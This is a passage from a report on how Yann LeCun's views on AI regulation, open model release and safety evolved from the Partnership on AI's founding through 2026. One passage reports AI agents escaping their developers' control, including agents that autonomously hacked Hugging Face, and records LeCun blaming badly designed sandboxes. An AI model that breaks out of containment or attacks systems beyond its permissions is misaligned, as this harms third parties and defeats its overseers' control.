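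The Partnership's own report on the 13 model developers found that the best performers had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest had made limited progress. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, lists the companies, seven of which are partners, including Meta, Google and OpenAI. The public still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an independent assessment of developers, identified areas where governments would need to intervene more aggressively to get missing information.

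Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, said in July 2026 that the field lacks "proof", not principles. The Partnership plans to open a public database of organizations' actions and results in spring 2027, along with an annual independent report. Organizations will supply the entries themselves, so the database's value will depend on how thoroughly the report's researchers check them.

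### Whether it delayed legislation

The Partnership has produced useful work, and at least one founding company changed its practices because of it. The evidence that the Partnership delayed legislation is much weaker. Access Now did not allege any such delay, and Ochigame did not identify a law that the Partnership had delayed. In the California case, its staff were trying to shape how a state used algorithms, and the bill they commented on expanded that use.

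Cities banned facial recognition without the Partnership's support. According to Indicator, governments in California, the European Union, India, South Korea and Vietnam had approved rules on AI labels or were about to bring them into force, despite the voluntary framework. But the Partnership has sometimes helped regulators. It says it contributed to the code of practice for the EU's AI Act and that several US agencies have cited its policy work.

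The Partnership may still have delayed regulation indirectly. The Intercept article argues that company money steered academic research toward adjusting controversial technologies and away from restricting them. If so, lawmakers may have heard fewer calls for strict laws. But the companies also lobbied separately and funded many other research centers, so it would be hard to tell how much the Partnership contributed to any delay.

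## How LeCun's later views on governance compare with his part in the Partnership

LeCun left the Partnership's board before most of the events its critics described, but he continued to speak about AI governance, first at Facebook and Meta and later as chairman of his own company. He went from serving on a board with representatives of rival companies to attacking some of those companies' leaders by name, but his view of what the law should cover changed much less.

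### Rules for uses of AI

In June 2021, LeCun told AFP that he generally preferred regulating particular applications of AI to regulating the technology. On this view, a government might regulate a diagnostic program or a driving system but not the research behind it. Barthelemy (2021) reported in *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* that LeCun thought the EU's newly proposed AI law was well-intentioned but feared it could slow researchers down and leave Europe behind.

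In the same interview, LeCun said some countries needed facial recognition because they had no simple way to verify people's identity, and that it could help people get bank accounts and social services. But he wanted "very strict regulations to protect privacy", so that nobody could identify people as they passed through public spaces. This went further than the Partnership's neutral position and came fairly close to the ban that Access Now wanted.

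### The Senate hearing of September 2023

On 19 September 2023, LeCun appeared before the US Senate's intelligence committee as Meta's chief AI scientist. In his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he cited the Partnership as evidence of his commitment to responsible AI. He wrote that he had long advocated the ethical use of AI and "that is why" he had co-founded the Partnership with representatives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. He did not mention that he had left the board almost five years earlier, or describe anything he had contributed. The statement shows that he still valued the connection, but it adds nothing to the limited record of what he did in the Partnership.

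LeCun also wrote of an "urgent need for governments to work together" on common AI standards, especially where existing rules had gaps. He said Meta would welcome work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. He praised the voluntary AI safety commitments companies had made to the White House. He said Meta had joined them because they reflected a consensus about things it had been "building into our products for years". If so, Meta probably had to change little to meet them.

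Senator Ron Wyden asked whether Meta could support his bill requiring companies to test their AI for harmful bias. LeCun said that he agreed with its basic principles but did not know the details, according to the transcript in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, asked whether the public should simply trust companies to test their own models. "That's why we have regulations," LeCun replied, and gave driving assistance and medical image analysis as examples of products that need them.

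Warner pointed out that Congress had done nothing about social media. LeCun said the companies had failed to predict some side effects of social networks but had since developed countermeasures, many of which used AI. Warner concluded that LeCun still mostly favored leaving decisions to the companies. This was a fair reading for general-purpose models, since LeCun's examples were finished products and he left testing the underlying models largely to their developers.

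LeCun said that before releasing Llama 2, a large language model (an AI system that generates text by predicting words), Meta had removed the most toxic material from its training data. He said a separate team had spent thousands of hours trying to make the model misbehave. Meta had also let hackers at the DefCon security conference attack it, and later rewarded people who reported weaknesses. Warner doubted that such tests would have caught the problems with the original Facebook. He said they would have shown that it brought people together but missed its effects on mental health and its use by Russia. LeCun had made much the same point in 2017, when he said companies could not foresee every misuse of their inventions.

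LeCun still wanted rival companies to act together on one subject, the labeling of AI-generated images. When asked about it, he said watermarks were feasible but the whole industry would have to adopt a common standard. The Partnership had launched its framework on synthetic media, with a similar aim, seven months earlier.

### From open research to open release

LeCun used much of his testimony to argue for open release, in which a company publishes a model so that others can download, run and change it. He thought this would make AI safer, because more people could look for weaknesses, and give researchers and smaller businesses tools they could not afford to build. He accepted that some models should remain private. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the law should require open models, LeCun said it should neither mandate them nor regulate them "out of existence".

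This goes beyond what the Partnership's founders promised in 2016, which was to publish the group's research under an open license and to support open research and dialogue. They did not promise to give away their models. LeCun explained to the senators why the difference matters. The code for the first Llama model was simple, he said, and the expensive part was the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. At the time only large companies could produce them. A company that publishes its weights therefore gives the model's abilities to everyone, including people who want to misuse them.

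Another witness, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, agreed that open source helps basic technology spread but was less convinced that it reduces the harms from powerful models. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can set and enforce rules for its users. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that once a company has released its weights, nobody can take them back or monitor how people use them, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*. This is a problem for LeCun's preference for regulating applications, because a fraudster who downloads a model will never submit a product for approval.

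LeCun defended openness more fully in July 2025, in a public conversation with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic. Thompson asked for empirical evidence that openness makes AI safer. LeCun pointed to the software that runs the internet, where more people examine open code and fix its faults sooner. He also cited academic safety studies that would be very difficult without access to the models. The studies are good evidence that openness helps safety research. The software comparison is weaker because a developer can publish a safer version of a model but cannot make people stop using the old one.

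According to the transcript in dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun said the biggest danger, at least in the short term, was that people would get all their information through AI assistants from a handful of companies on the American west coast or in China. He wanted many kinds of assistants with different languages, values and political leanings, for the same reason that a democracy needs a varied press. He had expressed a similar worry in 2017, when he called public concern about AI legitimate because of the internet giants' growing monopoly.

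### The comparison with aircraft

In the same conversation, LeCun said an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next jetliner was to blow up. He explained that jetliners are safe because engineers have worked on their reliability for decades, and said AI would become reliable in the same way. Developers would design systems that could pursue only the objectives people gave them, within built-in guardrails. They would have time to get this right because progress would be gradual. They would build something as intelligent as a rat or a cat before they matched a human, and he thought even a good path to human-level AI was at least five years away.

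The low probability is therefore a prediction about systems that nobody has built. LeCun said that today's language models work very differently from the design he proposed, and that specifying safe objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem".

Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world, while AI has hardly any rules. LeCun answered that it was "pretty much the same", because AI systems for medicine and driving also need careful testing and government authorization. He said chatbots had no such rules because the risk of major harm from them was small.

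His answer works for medicine and driving, but the comparison with aviation supports more regulation than he wants. As Thompson noted, Boeing has to meet detailed requirements for a new engine long before any passenger depends on it. The closest equivalent in AI would be checking the general model before developers put it into products, which is regulation of the technology. Aviation also keeps the kind of accident records that inspired the Partnership's incident database, so the comparison supports the cooperation LeCun joined in 2016 at least as well as it supports his confidence in the engineers.

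### Attacks on limits and slowdowns in 2026

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which builds "world models", AI systems that predict the physical consequences of actions. In June 2026 he condemned the US government for blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. Kitson (2026) reported in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* that he compared the move to banning the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said. He was defending access to models that a competitor had not published openly.

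That September, the leaders of several large AI companies called for slower development. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described this as a rare moment of agreement among the major labs. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reported that Anthropic also committed to using independent evaluators, and that Amodei repeated the call at a San Francisco conference, while the head of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, urged developers to "run as fast as you can".

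LeCun rejected the reasons for a slowdown in an interview published on 1 October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini asked him about recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. In the best known, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test their agents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

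LeCun was probably right about the sandboxes. Forlini noted that an OpenAI safety researcher had also criticized the labs' understanding of cybersecurity. LeCun's claim about the agents is harder to accept because, by Forlini's account, they carried out the hack autonomously. A better sandbox might have contained them, but the lack of one does not explain why they attacked another company. If the labs do keep making the same security mistakes, they have a good reason to share what they know, as LeCun argued in 2017.

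LeCun was harsher about the people warning of danger. He called Amodei "completely deluded" and said that Amodei and Altman were frightening the public and running the worst marketing campaign imaginable for their own industry. He also said that many people in AI safety had an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun argued that AI was not intelligent enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software development, he said, it mostly reproduced existing knowledge. He also said progress would be gradual and spread across many fields, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear. With suitable safety standards, he said, developing AI would be safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news report). But the exception for software development is awkward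 for his argument, because AI that is good at programming can help build better AI, which could make progress less gradual.

### What changed between 2016 and 2026

The table compares LeCun's views around the founding of the Partnership with his later ones. Some of the later entries come from 2023 and 2025, when he discussed regulation in more detail than he has since.

| Question | 2016–2017 | 2023–2026 |
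|---|---|---|
| Who should set rules? | Governments make laws; companies and outside groups work out best practices | Governments regulate products and agree on common standards |
| Should the rules bind? | Laws do; the Partnership's advice does not | Yes for medicine and driving; no special rules for chatbots; no enforced slowdown |
| How open should research be? | Companies should share results with their peers | They should also release many of their models |
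| Which harms matter most? | Inequality, bias and misuse | A few companies controlling what people learn through AI |

The biggest difference is in the kind of cooperation. In 2016, companies offered to exchange knowledge. A company could take part, ignore the advice and still release whatever it liked, and the exchange was useful even if some competitors stayed away. A slowdown would require each company to give something up, and it would fail if an important competitor carried on. It would therefore need a way to check what companies are doing and probably a law to stop them from cheating. LeCun had never agreed to anything like that, so he could oppose it without abandoning his 2016 position.

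### Principles, rivals or employers

The simplest explanation is that LeCun's principles stayed the same while other people's proposals changed. He was already dismissing an AI apocalypse in 2016. He relied on law to restrain companies in 2017, asked for rules on applications in 2021, and gave the same examples of regulated products in 2023 and 2025. Nobody at the launch of the Partnership was asking companies to slow down or to keep powerful models private, so he had no such proposals to oppose.

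His 2023 testimony does not fit this explanation perfectly, because standards for red teaming would apply to general models as well as finished products, which comes close to regulating the technology. He was speaking for Meta, and the company may have been more willing to accept such standards than he was. He may also have seen no conflict, since standards for testing a model need not restrict research.

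His opinion of the other labs clearly changed. In 2016 he wrote of "openly collaborating with our peers". Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he told people not to listen to AI companies' chief executives, because they had a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. In November he wrote on X that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in 2019, to get governments to ban open models and "stay in control". He was accusing Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules serve the established companies they were meant to restrain. Faisal reported that Anthropic says it never sought a ban.

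By that account, Amodei's campaign began after the two men had served on the Partnership's board together. But LeCun was looking back after years of quarreling, so the date is weak evidence of what he thought at the time. The labs had changed too. OpenAI was a non-profit when it joined the Partnership. In June 2026, LeCun said that keeping American AI models closed was a fundamental flaw.

LeCun still supports cooperation in general, despite his distrust of these companies. According to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, he is one of the people behind Project Tapestry, which uses federated learning, a method of training a shared model on data held in different places. LeCun had described such a plan in 2025, in which each country would keep its own data and send only what its copy of the model had learned.

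His employers' interests could also explain a good deal. Facebook gained from public trust in 2016 and from light European rules in 2021, and by 2023 Meta was releasing the kind of open models that LeCun defended in the Senate. But LeCun was one of the people inside Meta who had pressed it to publish Llama, so the company's policy partly followed his views. If he had only been speaking for Meta, he could also have dropped these positions after he left, but he has repeated them more bluntly, though The Decoder reported that he was already calling Amodei "deluded" about the dangers of AI while he worked there.

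AMI Labs has interests of its own, however. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists LeCun as the company's executive chairman. AMI raised €1 billion to develop an alternative to language models, so it benefits when investors believe that those models have serious limits. It describes itself as open source, so restrictions on open models could hurt it. A slowdown that applied only to the largest language models might help AMI, but one that covered any powerful AI might hurt it.

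His preference for regulating applications is harder to explain by self-interest alone, because the rules he supports would apply to his own company's work. Fortune (2025) reported that AMI's first partner, the health technology company Nabla, plans to use AMI's world models in products that American medical regulators can certify. AMI has been less strict about openness than LeCun's speeches suggest. Nabla gets access to the technology before anyone else, and in the interview *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, given at AMI's launch, LeCun spoke of sharing "selected research advances" with large industrial partners. Whether AMI publishes its best models once they are commercially valuable will be a better test of his principles than his criticism of other companies.
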